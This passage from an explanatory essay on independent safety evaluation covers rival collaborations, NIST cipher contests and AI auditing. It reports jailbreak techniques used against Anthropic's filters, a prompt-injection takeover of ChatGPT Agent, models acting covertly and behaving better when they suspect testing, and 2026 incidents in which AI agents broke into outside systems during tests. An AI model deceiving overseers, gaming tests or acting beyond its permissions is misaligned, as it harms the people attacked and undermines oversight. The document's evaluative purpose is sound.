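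Barbara Mellers, the arbiter, collected the data for three experiments they had designed together. Participants estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted a description. Each participant saw only one of the descriptions in the table, so nobody could compare them and notice the contradiction. After the first experiment, each rival could propose one more.

| Experiment | Other groups to estimate | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
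|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial test | One | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Hertwig's proposal | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Kahneman's proposal | Five, ranked before estimating | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |

The first result favored Kahneman. But a second character sketch, of a man called James, had produced no error, and the researchers suspected that the additional group in each question was affecting the answers. Hertwig removed that group, and his wording then worked as he had predicted. Kahneman called this a complete surprise. When he added five groups, the error returned.

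Neither Kahneman nor Hertwig had expected the additional groups to matter so much, and they still disagreed about why. In separate discussions, Kahneman called the explanation based on "and" conclusively rejected in two of the three experiments, while Hertwig thought it was too early to rule it out. But Hertwig accepted that ambiguity was only one cause, and Kahneman accepted that people sometimes don't judge by resemblance. Mellers and colleagues thought they had learned more than they would have from a series of published replies.

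They also drew up rules for future projects. Rivals should say beforehand which results would change their minds, and the arbiter should record these predictions. The arbiter should control the data and be free to publish with only one side if the other refuses to cooperate. In machine learning, that last rule would keep designers from quietly withdrawing a defense after an attack succeeded.

In an *Erratum* (2001), Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman apologized to Gary Latham, Miriam Erez and Edwin Locke for not knowing that they had used the same method in 1988. Outside researchers later repeated the joint paper's study. In *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) found the conjunction error again with Linda but not with James. They found no support for the explanation based on ambiguity.

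No one knows how often such projects finish. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, found 17 that rivals had completed or nearly completed, and one in which the two sides had given up and published separately. Failed projects leave few records, so these counts don't give a completion rate. Isch and colleagues contacted 87 people, and 29 replied, all from projects that had succeeded or were close to it.

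About 34% of respondents said somebody had changed their views, 24% said nobody had, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favored the other side. Kahneman said "People don't change their minds" in a later lecture, *Adversarial Collaboration*.

Most participants still rated the joint work above their other research, and none rated it below. Of the 29, 27 would do it again, though nine of them only under particular conditions. These opinions are weak evidence of quality because they come from people who had finished the work and were judging their own papers. One arbiter made a more useful observation, that both sides had perhaps exaggerated beforehand and that the results tended to show this.

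Joint work should be easier in machine learning security in one respect, because the results are less open to interpretation. Kahneman and Hertwig could explain the same averages differently, but a defended classifier either mislabels an altered image or doesn't. Attackers and designers can still argue about whether the change was within the threat model, though they can agree beforehand on which changes it allows. Isch and colleagues also recommend combining joint projects with registered reports, which journals accept based on the method before anyone has collected data. A designer whose paper had been accepted this way could invite a strong attacker without risking publication.

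### Competitions for encryption standards

Cryptographers have tested each other's work on a much larger scale. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several standards through public competitions in which teams publish complete designs and anyone may attack them. Competing teams have an obvious reason to attack each other's designs. Bernstein reports in *Cryptographic competitions* that one such contest, for a way of computing digital fingerprints of files, drew 64 entries from 200 cryptographers. He writes that these contests are generally thought to have greatly increased confidence in some of the designs.

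In 2017, NIST published 69 entries in a competition for encryption and digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers. In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), Daniel Bernstein, who had entered designs of his own, counted how many had been broken. He looked at the smallest version of each original entry and considered it broken if attacking it is known to be easier than trying every key of AES-128, a standard cipher.

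| Group of entries | Number | Known to be broken by December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All entries | 69 | 33 (48%) |
| Not broken during the first round | 48 | 12 (25%) |
| Chosen by NIST for the second round | 28 | 10 (36%) |
| Unbroken but not chosen | 20 | 2 (10%) |

Of the 33 failures, cryptographers found 21 during the first round, which lasted a little over a year. That is a good argument for giving many capable people both the full design and a reason to attack it. But a quarter of the entries that survived the round failed later, so surviving a year of public attack was only moderate evidence of security.

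The entries NIST chose did worse than those it passed over. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have given too much weight to speed, and that its choice may have drawn more attackers to the chosen designs. A study of joint defenses would also have trouble telling weaker designs from more heavily attacked ones. Four related designs failed at the same time, so the failures weren't independent. Bernstein knew of no quantitative study of whether competitions reduce security risks, and his own only compares groups within one competition.

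Researchers broke two of NIST's candidates in 2022. Ward Beullens, who was on the team behind a competing signature scheme, broke Rainbow. The other candidate, SIKE, had been under public review for more than four years, and NIST had just advanced it to the fourth round as one of four candidates (*Fourth Round Status Report*, 2025). That July, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that could recover SIKE's secret keys. Sutherland (2022), in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, reports that on a single processor core the attack broke the smallest of SIKE's four security levels in about an hour and the largest in about 20 hours. SIKE's designers now state on NIST's website that nobody should use it.

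The attack on SIKE relied on a theorem that Ernst Kani had published in 1997, according to The Quantum Insider's *Post-Quantum Safe Algorithm Candidate Cracked in an Hour on a PC*. SIKE's designers and their rivals could have read it, but for years nobody saw how to use it against the scheme. Microsoft had even offered $50,000 for breaking a much smaller version. Adding some of those rivals to the design team would probably not have helped, because they had missed it too.

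A more recent case counts against the idea that attackers need a designer's knowledge. HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had passed two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that an AI model found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher supervising it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The larger versions remained impractical to attack, but would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as their designers had claimed.

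Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June 2026, before publishing it, and the designers helped verify it. They withdrew HAWK from the competition on 29 July (The Hacker News, 2026).

Designers may become more useful for checking attacks than for finding them. In the same project, the model took a week to develop a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, and two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The HAWK attack was easier to check because they could run it and see whether it recovered the key. Most attacks on machine learning defenses can also be checked by running them, so the designers' help with checking should matter most when the two sides disagree about what the defense was supposed to guarantee.

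## How do AI developers and outside testers work together today?

The people who broke SIKE and the image defenses could study the full designs and run them themselves. Outsiders can't do that with most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Customers can send messages to a released model, but the developer keeps the parameters, the training records and any version without safeguards private. Outside testers need the developer's permission to see more, and the access agreement often also covers what they may publish.

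### Anthropic and OpenAI test each other's models

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models. They switched off some of the safeguards that normally surround the models so the testers could see what the models themselves would do. Each company wrote a report on the other's models, and they published the reports simultaneously, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

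Anthropic's half, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reported no extreme misbehavior by any model. It rated OpenAI's o3 better behaved than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 on most measures. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests, and Techzine mentions detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI's half found that the Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which reduced their mistakes but also made them less useful.

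A rival has a commercial reason to look for faults, like the competing teams in NIST's contests. But it also knows that the other company is testing its models in return, which may encourage restraint. Anthropic's conclusion that a competitor's model behaved better than its own shows no obvious sign of either bias. The choice of tests is a bigger limitation. Each company used tests it had developed in-house, probably with its own models in mind, so it may have missed weaknesses found only in the other's models.

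Staff of both companies later worked together on *The Attacker Moves Second*, but mostly attacked published research defenses, not each other's products.

### Anthropic's contests for attackers

Anthropic has also invited outsiders to attack its Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters meant to stop people from using a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. One filter checks the user's messages and another checks the model's answer as it is written. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a "constitution," a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

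*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first contest. Anthropic invited experienced attackers to test a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get the model to answer all ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical, so Anthropic built a more lenient version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025.

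| | Invited attackers | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Strict prototype | More practical version |
| Length | Two months | One week |
| Active participants | 183 | 339 |
| Estimated hours of work | Over 3,000 | About 3,700 |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| People who got every question answered | None with a single method | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1 |

Anthropic paid the winners of the public contest $55,000 in total. In Anthropic's own automated test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, the later version of the filters had reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. It had also increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and computing by about 24%. The filters clearly made attacks harder, but the first contest had made them look stronger than they were.

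The difference between zero and one universal jailbreak says little about which version was stronger. Suppose that attackers find one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours on average, and that every hour is equally likely to produce it. The chance of finding none in 3,000 hours is then

$$e^{-3000/3700} \approx 0.44$$

Even if the two versions had been equally strong, the first contest would have had a 44% chance of finding nothing. A company whose model has millions of users has to expect many more hours of attempts to break it than the thousands spent on testing.

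Anthropic chose the questions, decided what counted as success and wrote up both contests. The contestants had only black-box access and couldn't see the filters' scores or compare the protected model with an unprotected one.

### Government testers

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, had much better access to the same filters. In *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (September 2025), Anthropic says it gave both bodies early versions of the Constitutional Classifiers, models with and without protection, internal documents and the filters' scores.

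To get past the filters, the government testers hid forbidden requests in ciphers and made false claims, such as that a human had already reviewed the request. They also built a universal jailbreak that split a harmful conversation into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic says this attack led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching them.

OpenAI published a similar account that month, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI found two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user. An attacker who combined them with a prompt injection could take over the agent's session about half the time and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. In May 2025, the UK institute began testing OpenAI's protections against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased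 prototypes, a model trained not to refuse, and the reasoning of the program that monitors conversations. The institute sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI used them to repair its software and retrain its filters.

Both arrangements were voluntary and lasted for months, so the testers could attack the systems again after repairs. Few of the academic audits gave designers a chance to have their repairs retested. But the developers wrote the public accounts of these arrangements, so readers mostly have to trust the developers about how serious the weaknesses were and how well the repairs worked.

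The government bodies also publish under their own names. CAISI's 2025 evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models anyone can download, didn't depend on a developer's permission. On 4 August 2026, the UK institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during one of the institute's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the model was deliberately given internet access in that test and was running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards. The institute was therefore reporting a problem with its own test as well as with the model.

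### OpenAI and Apollo Research

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025) is a joint paper by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception. It concerns covert actions, such as a model secretly withholding information that matters to its task. OpenAI trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read and reason about a set of principles against such behavior before acting. The researchers then tested the models in 26 kinds of situations that differed from those used in training.

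The rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. An outside organization with only customer access could have measured such rates in the finished models, but it couldn't have compared each model before and after a particular kind of training, or read the models' full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to customers.

After the training, the models' reasoning more often included remarks that someone might be testing them. The researchers altered this reasoning to make the suspicion stronger or weaker. The models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being tested than when they didn't, so part of the improvement may disappear in ordinary use.

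This kind of finding is the most awkward for a designer because it casts doubt on the paper's main number, and OpenAI's researchers put their names to it. Both organizations also had an interest in publishing the paper, so we can't tell from it what would have happened if the training had failed completely.

### Two responses to the 2026 break-ins

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organizations during tests. OpenAI brought in outsiders while it was still investigating, whereas Anthropic first published an assessment by its own researchers.

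| | OpenAI's agents | Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|
| Report | August 2026 | September 2026 |
| Investigators | METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models | Anthropic's own researchers, with METR to follow |
| Who set the scope | METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions; OpenAI set the dates | Anthropic |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI, over three visits | About six weeks after the first disclosure |
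| Records | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files, supplied by OpenAI | About 481 million transcripts, most of them screened only by software |
| Could they run the main model again? | No | Yes |
| Control over the text | METR wrote it; OpenAI could remove non-public information | Anthropic |

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) answers seven questions, including how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide what they did. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, about whether the test itself had contributed to the behavior. The agreement excluded how training had produced the behavior, how well the safeguards had worked and whether OpenAI's planned fixes were adequate. METR had also recommended looking into such causes and acknowledged that a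 full investigation might take weeks or months, as The Decoder reported.

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the three pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them 1,196 transcripts chosen by a broader and simpler rule. To check how complete this set was, they then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages.

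The investigators still depended heavily on OpenAI. They could ask for data but not search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI had shut down the main model involved and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. Most transcripts were too long for a person to read, so the team had another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, analyze them. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been copies of that model. METR saw no sign that it lied in the analysis, but couldn't rule this out. METR took no payment from OpenAI but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to the model.

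METR could describe the terms of the investigation and state whether OpenAI had removed anything important. OpenAI allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had more than 100, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. With unusual candor, it writes that it worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This shows that a developer can influence an outside report without a formal veto, because the evaluator wants to be invited again.

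Anthropic's researchers had none of these access problems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* describes how they restarted models partway through an incident, changed the evidence the models saw, and recorded whether the models continued the attack. The researchers also examined the models' internal activity. METR couldn't have done either with the main OpenAI model.

But the researchers were judging their own employer's product, and the company's first explanation had been too favorable to it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The evaluation prompts had stated that the models had no internet access, and the models kept describing the real internet as a simulation, so the company concluded that they believed it was one. By September, it had revised that explanation because of the experiments. Claude Mythos 5 continued to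 act harmfully when the researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic now attributed the behavior to biased reasoning and recklessness, and said it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model had said.

The correction is believable because it made the company look worse. But it took about six weeks, and during that time outsiders had little they could use to check the original explanation. The company has since published the full transcript of the Mythos 5 incident so that others can test its new interpretation.

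Preparing for an outside investigation can itself uncover problems. Anthropic based its July report on a review of 141,006 test runs. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, its staff found a set that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident. They then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no others of similar severity. The agreement with METR covers all four incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks. It lets METR see transcripts from before and after the incidents and question employees, who are allowed to share confidential information.

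Outside testers also contributed to the four incidents. All four happened in exercises built by Irregular, a company that tests models for Anthropic, after a misconfiguration left the exercises connected to the internet. Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before running unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards.

### METR's changing terms

METR has worked with developers since at least 2023, when it assessed GPT-4 and an early Claude model. It worked with the developer on most of the assessments listed in its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. The few it made without any company's involvement were of DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR accepts free access from companies but no payment.

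METR's access has varied a great deal, even with one company in one year. In June 2026, METR (2026) reported on Claude Mythos 5 before its release. It had tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, using the same interface as customers and a little extra information from Anthropic. The tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR judged that the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on general trends and on what Anthropic told it.

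Earlier that year, four competing developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) had given METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR wanted to assess the risk from AI agents that the companies use themselves, which a test of released products would miss.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and desks. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions but can require METR to remove some sensitive information. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have relevant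 expertise, hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face, the target of OpenAI's agents.

Two reviews published within about two weeks of each other show how the terms changed. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under the older agreement. They had only the company's internal report to go on. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but this wasn't an independent evaluation in the strict sense because Anthropic could have stopped publication or removed any passage.

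In November, METR published its first findings under the new terms, on how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. This time the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR could disclose the removal and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss.

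So Anthropic cut nothing while it had a veto, but cut a great deal after giving it up. The new terms aren't necessarily worse, since the November team had seen many secrets and the October reviewers few. The new terms also allowed METR to disagree publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models the company had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but METR thinks they may already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. With so much of the evidence missing, readers can't easily judge who is right.

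### Auditors by 31 December

In all of these cases except the tests of downloadable models, the developer decided whether to give outside testers access. The White House has asked developers to do somewhat more. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. In October the administration's AI task force told companies to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

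The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies and the task force agreed on these:

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
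| Try to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

Stan (2026) gives this list in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* and points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who has not yet seen anything. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. When the companies signed in September, the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

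The word "auditor" also covers very different jobs. A financial auditor checks a company's books against established standards. The six companies don't need even their own minimum standards until a month after they hire the auditors. METR's six people at Anthropic, by contrast, are forming their own view of how dangerous the models are.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Union's AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose AI model without the developer's consent. The Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 92, it may evaluate a model if the developer's documents aren't enough to show that it complies with the law, or to investigate risks that could affect the whole Union. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access through the customer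 interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict the model's sale in Europe. Unlike the companies that invited METR, the developer doesn't choose the evaluators or decide when they start.

These powers may not apply to incidents like the break-ins of 2026. The act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the models broke into outside systems during tests. The exemption could matter a good deal in OpenAI's case, because METR estimates that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model OpenAI never intended to release.

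## How should an independent safety evaluation be set up?

Developers and outside testers have mostly negotiated their terms case by case, usually with the developers in the stronger position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes standard rules under which outsiders would check developers' safety claims against confidential evidence, much as accountants check a company's books. Several coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from more of this work. Their advice is still useful because much of it addresses mistakes that researchers made with image defenses and that companies made in other industries.

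### Who picks the testers?

Most defenses that failed in the audits of 2016 to 2020 had passed tests their designers chose. Hiring an outside evaluator only partly solves this, since a developer can pick someone who is unlikely to find much. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused trouble elsewhere. Stan reports that the six companies in the White House accord will nevertheless each hire their own.

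A government could choose the testers, but governments have interests too. The US government's AI testing center, now called CAISSI, is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Brundage and colleagues propose creating a nonprofit body to accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from those who do it badly. Their model is the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. If such a body also assigned auditors to developers, a developer could object to an auditor because of a conflict of interest but couldn't choose its own.

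The main difficulty with strict rules is the shortage of qualified people. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full time on evaluating the safety of frontier models, and many experts in the field own shares in the companies concerned. Brundage and colleagues would bar anyone with a direct stake in a company from leading its audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction.

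### What do the testers need to know?

Keeping the method secret did little to protect the watermarks in the BOWS contest, and missing details about the image defense Sabre led to a long dispute over what the defense was. Both cases support giving testers detailed information. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what testers gain from each kind of access.

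Black-box testers can't study a filter separately from the model behind it, so they can mistakenly attribute the model's own refusals to the filter. White-box testers can also train the model further to see what it can do, since training on a few harmful examples can almost entirely undo a language model's safety training.

Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access, which covers code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. Testers who know what the developer has already tried can test other things.

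Developers worry that outsiders will leak their secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce this risk:

- Testers run their analyses on the developer's servers through an interface that doesn't let them copy the parameters.
- They write their tests using a mock version of the model, and the developer runs the finished tests on the real one.
- They work at the developer's offices, as international inspectors do at nuclear plants.

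None of these is perfectly safe, because some results that look harmless could help an outsider reconstruct the model's parameters. But Casper and colleagues point out that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, since AI companies regularly recruit from one another.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for starting with black-box tests, which show how the system behaves in practice and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper treats them as the minimum for any useful audit and asks when testers need more access. One answer is whenever the developer claims that an attack is impossible or very rare. Even if real attackers would have only black-box access, white-box testers can find the same weaknesses faster.

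European officials may get much deeper access. The AI Act mentions source code but not model weights. Draft rules would add the weights, the computers that run the model and every level of access the developer's staff have, according to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the draft.

The developer, on the other hand, should know less about the tests, because if it can watch them, it can train the next model to pass. Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to keep or train on the test questions, and suggest planting marked data among them so that testers can later detect a breach. Some tests also have to be unannounced. To test whether a company notices criminals spreading a harmful task over several accounts, a team must use ordinary accounts, because the company would treat known testers differently.

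### How much time and money?

A test that stops early makes a system look safer than it is, as Anthropic's first contest for attackers did. Nasr and colleagues therefore assume that attackers have plenty of computing power. They accept a defense as secure if breaking it would take more computing power than anyone has, as in cryptography, but not if a cluster of ordinary AI chips could break it in a day.

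Brundage and colleagues define four levels of audit, so that readers know how much effort is behind a verdict:

| Level | Duration | Access | Rough cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | $300,000–600,000 | Gaps between what the company writes and what it does |
| 2 | Months | Some of the model's internals, company records and interviews with staff | $1 million or more | Problems in systems the auditors didn't sample; deliberate concealment |
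| 3 | Several years | Everything, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus records that reveal tampering and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Ways of cheating that nobody has thought of |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider level 3 very difficult at present and level 4 infeasible. The cost estimates are rough guesses and may be too low, since METR used about $400,000 worth of model access in its six days at OpenAI.

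Even level 1 may be too expensive for a small company, and a long audit delays a product. Testers with limited time could start with what matters to the decision at hand. France's AI evaluation institute recommends this approach, according to a summary on the website of UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. If a company is deciding whether to let a model browse the web, for example, tests for prompt injection should come before most others.

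### What do 300 failed attacks show?

Suppose that testers make 300 independent attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with it, set that chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099$$

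The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 1%. This means that if the rate were 1% or higher, a test like theirs would have less than a 5% chance of finding no successful attacks. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%.

A rate of 1% sounds low, but an attacker can also try 300 times. The chance of at least one success is then

$$1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$$

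Even if all 300 attempts fail, the test can't rule out that an attacker who makes as many attempts will almost certainly succeed. The highest success rate per attempt that the test can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, which is 1% here. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but 300 attempts can't show this. Lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts, and a determined attacker may be able to make 3,000 too.

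The calculation also requires the attempts to be independent. If the testers had only ten ideas and tried 30 wordings of each, the wordings of one idea might succeed or fail together. The testers would then effectively have made ten attempts, and the limit would be 26% instead of 1%.

Most importantly, the limit applies only to the kinds of attempts the testers made. Carlini and colleagues explain that a few hundred random samples are often enough to measure a system's average performance but can't establish its worst-case performance. Standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but Nasr and colleagues' adaptive search defeated both nearly every time. Testers who report a limit of 1% should therefore say which attacks they tried and whether they adapted those attacks to the safeguard.

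### Freezing the system and testing it again

Sabre's designers changed their defense after each attack. Outsiders may not notice when a commercial model changes. Rando and colleagues point out that companies often update their models without saying so, which makes results nearly impossible to reproduce.

The developer should set aside a fixed copy of the model for the testers, including everything that affects its behavior, such as filters, standing instructions and tools. Brundage and colleagues point out that small changes, such as connecting the model to a new tool or relaxing a filter, can invalidate a finding. From level 2 up, their auditors would compare statistical "signatures" of the tested model and the one customers use to check that they are the same.

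Freezing the system during a test has a drawback, because a company that learns of a dangerous weakness shouldn't leave it in place until the test ends. The company can fix the public version at once and keep the old one for the testers. But the more it fixes, the less the finished report will apply to the product in use.

Tests need to be repeated as a model changes, though nobody could audit a model again after every small update. Brundage and colleagues propose matching the schedule to how fast things change. Auditors would examine a company's management and security once or twice a year, and review its models after a major release or a serious incident. Software would monitor a model's behavior continuously. Auditors would state the conditions each verdict depends on, and the verdict would lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The plan's weakness is that experts haven't agreed on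 how large a change has to be before a new test is necessary.

A second test should include new attacks as well as those from the first. If the testers only repeat the old attacks, a developer can pass by blocking just those, as designers of image defenses did with static tests.

### Who writes the verdict?

Testers need the developer's help to avoid errors, such as mistaking an intentional feature for a bug. But a developer who helps can also influence the report, as when METR changed the tone of its report on the OpenAI break-in after the company's comments.

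Brundage and colleagues would let the developer comment only at set points, to correct factual errors or supply missing evidence. The auditors would document these comments and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. An arbitrator would settle disputes. It might also help if the testers gave their draft to a third party before the developer saw it, so that anyone investigating a complaint could compare it with the later version.

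The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, gives outsiders a smaller role. In its account, the companies' own teams assess the risks, and outsiders may confirm or supplement their work "where appropriate." The advantage is that the people who know the system best make the judgment, but they also work for the company that wants to release it.

Part of the disagreement disappears if reports separate the test findings from the decision about whether to release the product. Testers are in the best position to report how often an attack worked, for example in 12 of 300 attempts. Whether the product is safe enough to release also depends on its benefits and on how much risk the public should accept. Testers have no special authority on either question, but they should still be free to give their opinion.

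### The right to publish

A contract can prevent a dispute like the one over Edward Felten's attacks on music watermarks. It could let the testers publish after a fixed delay for repairs and list the few kinds of information the developer may remove.

If developers can decide which reports are published, even honest tests become misleading. Suppose a company commissions five tests of 300 attempts each, and the true success rate is 1%. The chance that at least one of the five records no successes is about 22%, and the company could publish only that one. Testers can prevent this by announcing every test before it starts. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that testers register their questions, measurements and criteria for success beforehand, so that nobody can adjust them to fit the results.

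Fixed deadlines have a drawback, since a weakness in a model may have no quick repair and publication tells criminals about it. Several companies may also need to act, because the same attack often works on different models. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) examined 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI and found little coordination among them. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models had to report it to each company. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and one form had 53 fields while another had seven.

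Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to many recipients. They consulted 49 experts and found that people who report flaws want a short form, while recipients want more detail. So the form requires only six answers and asks further questions depending on the type of flaw. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) similarly proposes coordination centers where companies could subscribe to reports about particular models. If all affected companies hear of a flaw at the same time, they can also agree on one publication date.

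Independent researchers without a contract need a safe harbor, which is protection from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. Brundage and colleagues would grant it only to people who test in good faith, report responsibly and don't misuse what they find. They also warn against shielding so many people that nobody is liable when something goes wrong.

### Payment and conflicts of interest

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors get most of their income from a few large clients. Paying auditors the same whatever they find isn't enough, because they may still hope for the next contract. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides 10% or 15% of its income. Brundage and colleagues doubt that AI auditors could stay below such a limit, because there are so few frontier developers.

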